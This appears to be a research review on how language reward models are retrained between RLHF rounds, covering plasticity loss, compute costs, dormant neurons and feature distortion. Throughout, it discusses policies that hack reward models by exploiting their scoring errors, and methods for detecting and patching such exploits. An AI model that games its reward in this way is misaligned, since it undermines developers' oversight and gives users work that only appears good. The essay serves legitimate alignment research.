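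However, R2M gets no new labels. In each round, it takes the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest and trains the model to keep ranking them in that order. If an exploit has the highest score, this training widens its lead. The hidden states may help the model detect a problem, but nothing in the loss marks the exploit as an error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that rewards a model generates for itself often fail to produce a reliable evaluator without human preference data. It also warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt together can settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

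R2M's loss also has a second part, which is meant to keep the scores in a group of responses from becoming too similar, a problem Huang and colleagues found worse with R2M than with an ordinary reward model. This part first rescales the group's scores as GRPO does, then rewards the model for concentrating on a few responses. As written, the formula can't reward a wider spread, because the rescaling cancels it. It can only favour making one response stand out from the others, whether or not that response is good.

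Huang and colleagues attribute the overly similar scores to the policy's responses, which become more alike as training goes on. The similar scores could also be a symptom of coarser features, and so of lost plasticity, but the researchers didn't measure the reward model's plasticity. Only the small module and scoring layer could have lost any, because the rest of the network stayed frozen, and the module was new at the start.

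For summaries, continuing to train an existing reward model lowered the win rate by about 8 points compared with leaving it frozen, whether the model was trained further in advance or only its scoring layer was updated. Self-generated labels could explain the drop from updating the scoring layer, but the advance training used real preference labels. Huang and colleagues suggest that the reward model had already learned most of what it could from such data. Overfitting, unsuitable data or lost plasticity could also be responsible, and these explanations can't be distinguished without a freshly trained reward model for comparison.

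### What developers do between rounds

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected new comparisons with their latest policy in each round and trained a new reward model instead of continuing to train the old one. According to Wolf and colleagues, the aim was to make scores more reliable for high-scoring responses, where the original data were thin. Bai's team also restarted the policy each round.

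The same work illustrates why developers keep old comparisons when they add new ones. A reward model trained only on comparisons about helpfulness did far worse than chance on comparisons about harmlessness, and vice versa. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 lowered the accuracy of a 13-million-parameter reward model by 7.4%, but that of a 52-billion-parameter model by only 1.5%. A large reward model may therefore tolerate heavy emphasis on a few new comparisons better than a small one.

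The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the developers of InternLM2, a Chinese language model, patched their reward model. After each round of PPO, they looked for new forms of reward hacking and built comparisons from responses written early and late in that round. Between 20 and 100 such pairs were enough to largely stop a given exploit. In a slower process, they also added human judgements of responses from several stages of training. Over three rounds, they added thousands of patches and other new comparisons.

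This is the most direct report that a language reward model remained easy to correct. The original training set had up to 2.4 million pairs, so 100 patches would be one pair in 24,000. The developers' loss function probably helped. It multiplies the usual loss for a correctly ranked pair by

$$\big(1 - 2(P - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)^2$$

where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice, and it leaves wrongly ranked pairs unchanged. A pair ranked wrongly by 2 points normally has 17 times the loss of one ranked correctly by 2 points. With this factor, it has 295 times the loss, so a few exploits can have a large effect on training.

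The developers don't specify whether they added the patches to a reward model they kept training or to a new one. They trained for only one pass over the data, which limits the damage that continued training could have done. Patching three times is also a weak test of whether the hundredth patch would work as well as the first.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing plasticity. They trained one critic starting from the reward model's weights and another starting from the fine-tuned language model that the reward model was trained from. The critic that started from the reward model had a higher loss for the first few iterations but a consistently lower one after about 20, and its policy earned higher rewards. Training on millions of preferences had therefore made the network better at learning a related task, which is the opposite of plasticity loss. However, predicting reward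 is so similar to scoring responses that knowledge carried over from the first task could have outweighed a small loss of plasticity.

Newer reports give little detail about retraining. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that developers using RLHF in production repeatedly update the reward model, but not whether they restart it. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that repeated rounds improved Claude and Llama 2, but that the data and training details were not fully available to outside researchers. Public evidence may therefore not reflect what the largest developers do now.

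Some recent methods do not retrain the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model and adds a penalty for long responses. The released policy comes from iteration 29 of training with this reward. Loss of plasticity could matter here only if it had damaged the reward model before that model was released.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) penalizes reward hacking with rules kept outside the reward model. During training, a separate language model reads the policy's responses, looks for new forms of reward hacking and writes rules against them. A judge checks later responses against these rules, and violations lower the reward. The system drops a rule once the policy no longer breaks it. These penalties can correct an exploit without the reward model learning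 anything, so loss of plasticity doesn't limit the correction. But the reward model may still overrate the exploit, and the policy could return to it after the rule is dropped.

### The cost of restarting and continuing

Restarting is expensive mainly because the new reward model has to train on the old comparisons again. Suppose each of $k$ rounds adds $n$ comparisons, and each new reward model makes one pass over everything collected so far. The total number of pairs processed is

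$$n + 2n + \dots + kn = \frac{nk(k+1)}{2}$$

A reward model that continues and trains only on new comparisons processes $nk$ pairs. Restarting therefore costs $(k+1)/2$ times as much.

| Schedule | Rounds | Cost of restarting, relative to continuing on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 4 | 2.5 times |
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic | About 8 | 4.5 times |
| R2M, dialogue task | 100 | 50.5 times |
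| Asghari and colleagues, online | About 3,100 | About 1,550 times |

Restarting the reward model is practical for a few large rounds but not after every batch. Huang and colleagues say that full retraining in every iteration takes too much compute, and the arithmetic for 100 rounds is consistent with that. Continuing to train the same model saves compute only if the developer skips old comparisons, which risks forgetting. A full pass over the pool in every round takes as much compute as restarting. Mixing each new batch with an equal amount of old data would take about twice as much compute as using new data alone, however many rounds there are.

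Continuing to train the same reward model, instead of restarting it each round, would also have saved almost no computation in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Multiplying a network's size by the number of responses it trains on gives a rough estimate of training work. By that measure, the 70-million-parameter reward models needed about 2% as much work as the policies, even with a restart and pooled data in every round. A complete run of four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics processor, plus 18 hours for the gold model to score the results.

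The reward model's share of the computation is larger when it is the same size as the policy, as in Asghari and colleagues' experiments. For each batch in the online method, the reward model trains on 128 responses and the policy on 512. Restarting the reward model eight times would raise its average to 576 responses per batch, slightly more than the policy's. But the policy also generates 2,048 responses per batch, and restarting the reward model wouldn't increase that number. Asghari and colleagues describe periodic retraining as computationally onerous, but their version also restarts the policy.

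Developers don't have to restart the reward model every round. In a run of 100 rounds, they could continue training it on new data and replace it after every tenth round with a fresh one trained on the whole pool. This would take 6.5 times as much compute as continuing alone, compared with 50.5 times for restarting every round. A single restart at the end would only double the compute used to train the reward model and would need no new human judgements. It would also provide a fresh reward model for comparison, which Asghari and colleagues and Huang and colleagues lacked.

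## Plasticity and internal representations in language reward models

Restarting a reward model is worthwhile only if continued training would make it worse at learning. Most of the evidence for such a decline comes from small networks that play games or classify images. Recent experiments have also tested language models, but as text generators rather than reward models. Other researchers have looked inside reward models for features associated with overoptimization.

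### Language models trained on one language after another

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight language models from scratch, with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle with another sample of text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages, and then discarded the copy.

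They measured how fast each copy learned by the area under its error curve, $A_k$ for the copy made after cycle $k$, and tracked the percentage change since the first cycle:

$$100 \times \left(\frac{A_k}{A_1} - 1\right)$$

A positive value means slower learning. Every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The decline began right after the first cycle in the 5- and 12-million-parameter models, but only after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model. The larger models first improved because knowledge of other languages helped them, and for the largest, the area fell by more than 1.5%. The researchers reset the optimizer before each language, so running averages left over from earlier languages can't explain the decline.

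The point at which learning starts to deteriorate roughly follows a power law,

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{\,0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of 5-billion-token blocks. A model ten times larger lasts 6.7 times as long. The law predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this fits a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, in which 1-billion-parameter models did worse at fine-tuning after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent harm at 2 trillion. But the law comes from eight models, two of which fit it poorly, and 7 billion parameters is 22 times the size of the largest.

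Three of the smaller models also declined when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the decline did not require abrupt changes of language. On the mixture, the 27-million-parameter model began to learn more slowly than at its first test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. Most language reward models start from a pretrained network, so they may have lost some plasticity before they train on any comparisons.

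However, the loss was small, and the experiment compared each model with an earlier version of itself. The definition in Klein and colleagues' survey instead compares a model with a randomly initialized network. A model in this experiment could be well past its peak ability to learn Vietnamese and still learn it much faster than a randomly initialized network.

### Too many passes over demonstrations

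Developers often train a language model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, tested what happens when this stage goes on too long. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths solutions and saved it after 2 passes over the data and again after 32.

| Before reinforcement learning | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
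| Training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy of the next-token prediction | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Test problems solved in one attempt | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Further problems solved with several attempts | 15.3% | 11.2% |

The model trained for 32 passes was slightly better at first but gained much less from reinforcement learning. Its gradients were larger throughout, yet its weights moved less. Dead or saturated neurons are an unlikely cause because they would make gradients smaller. Large gradients can produce little movement if they keep changing direction and cancel out. This would fit the researchers' finding that over-trained models sit in a region where the loss curves sharply.

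A lack of variety in the policy's responses could also explain the result. Wolf and colleagues blamed this for the policies that failed to recover in their experiments. A policy with an entropy of 0.024 almost always picks the same token. If this explanation is correct, the result doesn't carry over to reward models, which learn from whatever comparisons a developer supplies. Training both versions on new demonstrations would distinguish between the explanations, because learning from demonstrations doesn't require variety in the model's own responses.

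Liu, Liu and colleagues propose averaging the over-trained weights with those of the base model, then restoring the base values of the neurons that contribute most to overconfident predictions. They report that this recovered the gains from reinforcement learning and improved results on unfamiliar tasks. A developer could easily apply the averaging step to a reward model, since the original pretrained weights are usually still available.

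### Resets during preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the exact solution to the RLHF objective, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\tau}$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. DPO puts this expression into the usual preference loss, where $c(x)$ cancels out. The policy is then also an implicit reward model, because its own probabilities determine the scores. With $\tau = 0.1$, a response that has become twice as likely as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ outscores one that has become half as likely by 0.14 points. Since DPO trains a language model with the same kind of loss as an ordinary reward model, its effects on plasticity are relevant here.

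Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, repeated the heavy-priming test from robot control on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it with DPO 200 times on one small batch of maths comparisons, then continued normally with the rest of the data. On maths questions, the primed model never caught up with one trained normally throughout. Extreme repetition can do lasting damage to a language model trained on preferences, but few developers would train this way.

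Their method, LoRR, uses each batch three times. Before each update, it moves some of the weights halfway back to their values in the initial policy:

$$\theta \leftarrow 0.5\,\theta + 0.5\,\theta_{\text{init}}$$

The researchers call this shrink-and-perturb, although it adds no random noise and pulls weights towards the initial policy instead of towards zero. By default it applies only to the output weights of the attention layers. LoRR also mixes in some of the original data and adds a loss for imitating preferred responses.

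On six maths benchmarks, the Llama model averaged 26.1% with ordinary DPO, 27.2% with three rounds of DPO without resets and 28.4% with LoRR. Only part of the gain came from resetting weights. Removing only the weight reset from LoRR lowered the score on one benchmark from 43.0% to 41.7% and on another from 37.9% to 36.1%. Ordinary DPO with a much stronger KL penalty averaged 27.5%, so a large part of LoRR's benefit may come from keeping the policy close to its starting point.

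Liu, Wang and colleagues also counted dormant neurons during training.

| Training step | Llama, DPO | Llama, LoRR | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, LoRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 15.5% |
| 40 | 44.6% | 7.3% | 43.9% | 31.4% |
| 80 | 54.2% | 15.9% | 22.8% | 15.1% |
| 120 | 57.3% | 13.2% | 36.1% | 13.5% |
| 160 | 59.5% | 9.3% | 27.3% | 13.0% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 16.9% | 25.6% | 13.0% |

The LoRR paper describes a rapid, steady build-up of dormant neurons under ordinary DPO. That fits the Llama model fairly well, but in the Qwen model the share of dormant neurons peaked at step 40 and then fell unevenly. LoRR did keep the share lower than ordinary DPO did in both models at every later step.

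These percentages may exaggerate how much the networks changed. By step 40, the Llama model's 3 billion weights had moved a total distance of 0.71, which is a typical change of about 0.00001 per weight. Such small changes seem unlikely to have silenced more than a third of the neurons. A neuron counts as dormant if its activation varies much less from token to token than the average for its layer, so, as with the original dormancy score, the share of dormant neurons can rise without any neuron falling silent. The researchers didn't test whether the models with more dormant neurons were slower to learn from new comparisons.

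The benchmark gains also don't show that LoRR made anything harder to exploit. The preferences came from a frozen reward model, ArmoRM, which ranked five responses to each prompt. A policy could solve more maths problems while learning to exploit ArmoRM's errors. Omitting the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either, since Rafailov and colleagues found overoptimization in methods like DPO.

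### Counting dormant neurons in a transformer

The original dormancy score suits ReLU, which returns exactly zero when a neuron's sum $z$ is negative. Many language models use smoother activation functions such as GeLU, which returns $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| Sum $z$ | GeLU output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | −0.012 |
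| −0.75 | −0.170 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 |

A GeLU neuron's output is almost never exactly zero, so almost no neurons would count as dormant at a threshold of zero. Some do at a higher threshold, but they aren't necessarily stuck. A neuron whose summed input stays near 0.01 has almost no output but can still learn freely. If the sum stays near −0.75, the neuron has a clear output but learns very little, because the slope there is almost zero.

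Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the original score, averaged it over every token in a sample of text, and set the threshold at 0.01. They treat a low score as a sign that a neuron contributes little compared with the rest of its layer, not that it is inactive. The LoRR experiments used a variance measure instead. A neuron that returns 0.5 for every token counts as active under the original score but dormant under the variance measure, because it gives the next layer no information about the text. The two sets of percentages are therefore not comparable.

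Which neurons count as dormant also depends on the text used to test them. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used Vietnamese, which the models had not been trained on, so a neuron that responds only to Russian would have counted as dormant. For a reward model, the sample should include responses from the latest policy, because a neuron that is inactive on ordinary answers might be one of the few that respond to an exploit.

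Even with a suitable definition, dormancy was a poor indicator of plasticity in these models. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the neurons became dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, and its share of dormant neurons stopped rising after the fifth cycle while its learning kept getting worse. The average size of the weights was no better an indicator. In the 106-million-parameter model, it fell between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while learning was deteriorating.

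The researchers also examined the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. Some heads began spreading their attention almost evenly, while others focused on very few tokens. Sometimes this happened to an entire layer. Evenly spread heads became more common before the decline in the 106-million-parameter model but after it in the 12-million-parameter one, so they aren't a reliable warning sign either. Counts of dormant neurons miss these changes because they cover only the layers between the attention layers.

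### Distorted features

Researchers who study reward models have mostly looked for internal features that predict overoptimization, whether or not these affect later learning. One concern is damage to pretrained features. A new reward model usually has a randomly initialized scoring layer, and the gradients that pass through it can distort the features underneath. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, reduced this distortion by keeping the language model's original output layer and training on two losses at once:

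$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The second loss is low if the network can still generate the preferred responses. The table shows the accuracy of 2-billion-parameter reward models trained on 400,000 comparisons. The last two columns show accuracy on datasets that differ from the training data.

| Reward model | Held-out training data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
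|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary training | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| With the text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

Freezing the features gave the worst results, so the features need to change during training. But limiting the changes worked better than leaving them unrestricted, especially on unfamiliar data. A reward model that adapts more readily to its training comparisons is therefore not always better.

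Yang and colleagues also measured exploitability. They trained reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then used them to select the best of up to 405 responses. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the gold score rose by about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. Under PPO, both the gold and proxy scores rose with the text loss, but with ordinary reward models the gold score soon began to fall while the proxy score rose. The advantage remained when they reversed a quarter of the labels.

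This is good evidence that the way preference training changes a network's features affects how easily a policy can exploit it. Yang and colleagues didn't retrain the reward models on new comparisons, so the result isn't evidence about plasticity. The text loss might preserve general features that help with later learning, or it might limit the changes needed to correct an exploit.

### Features of uneven length

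Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overoptimization to the length of the feature list $h$, treated as a vector. A reward model's score is

$$r = \lVert v \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\psi$$

where $v$ holds the final weights and $\psi$ is the angle between $v$ and $h$. The preference loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows. The researchers found that $\lVert v \rVert$ stays close to 1 during training, so the network widens the gap mainly by changing $h$. The lengths of $h$ then become more uneven, and an unfamiliar response can get an extreme score just because its features are unusually long.

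Their remedy adds a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch, multiplied by a small constant. They describe it as a way to restrain extreme scores. But a batch with scores of 10 and −10 has an average of zero and incurs no penalty. Over many random batches, the expected penalty is

$$\mu^2 + \frac{s^2}{B}$$

where $B$ is the number of pairs in a batch, and $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the pairs' average scores. The penalty therefore discourages giving both responses to a prompt very high or very low scores, but it doesn't limit the gap between them. In the experiments, it did make the lengths of $h$ more even.

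The improvement in accuracy was modest. Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons and tested them on new prompts with responses from language models absent from the training data. They measured agreement with a gold model by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The penalty raised $\tau$ for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward model from 0.587 to 0.611, or from about 79.4% of pairs in the right order to 80.5%. A loss designed to further widen the score gaps lowered $\tau$ to 0.556, which supports their explanation. Normalizing the scores to remove the effect of length lowered it to 0.528, so length also carries useful information.

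The penalty had a clearer effect on a trained policy. The gold score stopped improving in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalty. In a larger test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty made the policy's responses 39% shorter and raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 9.0%. On a benchmark of difficult comparisons, a stronger version of the penalty raised accuracy on the hardest pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on the easiest from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

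The same study reports the effective rank of the features, the measurement that comes closest to measuring plasticity. It calculates this rank from the entropy of the singular values instead of counting the largest ones, but the results can be similar. For singular values of 60, 39.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the formula gives 2.02 and the count is 2. The ordinary reward model's features had an effective rank of 23.3 on its training data and 33.8 on the benchmark. With the penalty, the ranks were 33.5 and 33.6.

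A low rank can be a sign of lost plasticity, but these numbers aren't evidence that the ordinary reward model had lost capacity, because its features used as many directions on unfamiliar data as the other model's did. Hong and colleagues interpret the difference between its two ranks as overfitting to the training data. Testing whether the low rank also slows learning would require retraining both models on the same new comparisons.

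### Exploits as outliers

Miao and colleagues designed a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each response into a set of features $z$ that should keep only what helps to predict preferences. A misleading cue such as length can still remain in $z$ if it predicts preferences in the training data.

In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model stood out in these features. The researchers relied on GPT-4 to identify such responses. They then measured how far each response was from those of the policy before reinforcement learning, using the Mahalanobis distance

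$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the earlier policy's features. The distance counts a shift as large if the features rarely vary that much in that direction. A shift of 5 gives a distance of 5 where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.5 where it is 10. Miao and colleagues flag a response if fewer than 1% of ordinary responses would be so far away, and use the share of flagged responses as a measure of reward hacking. They also use the distance as a penalty during training, in place of the usual KL penalty.

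This measure tracks how far the policy has moved and doesn't test whether the reward model can still learn. Lost plasticity could still make it less reliable, because an exploit will no longer be an outlier if the features become too coarse to distinguish it from a good answer. Retraining also changes the features, so a developer would have to recalculate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ each time.

None of these studies counted dormant neurons in a language reward model while a policy trained against it. The work on DPO counted dormant neurons but didn't measure exploitability. Yang, Hong and their colleagues did measure it, but they didn't test how well the reward models could still learn.

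### How much training a reward model gets

Preference training usually gives a language reward model little time to lose plasticity. Yang and colleagues trained their largest, 8-billion-parameter model for a single pass over about 700,000 comparisons, or 0.7 billion tokens if each comparison contains 1,000. The power law from the multilingual experiment predicts a decline after about 10 trillion tokens for a model of this size. The law describes training from scratch on general text, so it is only a rough guide to preference training, but the two figures differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Any plasticity lost during pretraining would also be missing from a fresh copy of the pretrained network, so restarting from that copy wouldn't restore it.

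Training repeatedly on the same data seems more dangerous for plasticity than training on a lot of data. The language models that clearly became harder to train had made 32 passes over the same demonstrations or 200 updates on the same batch. Most of the language reward models described so far made between one and five passes over their comparisons, but the reward models in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues trained on each comparison thousands of times.

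A developer who keeps training one reward model on a growing pool of comparisons can unintentionally train it on the same data many times. If the model makes one full pass over the pool in each round, by the end of round 32 it will have trained on the first batch 32 times and on each batch 16.5 times on average. A fresh reward model that makes one pass over the same pool trains on each comparison once.
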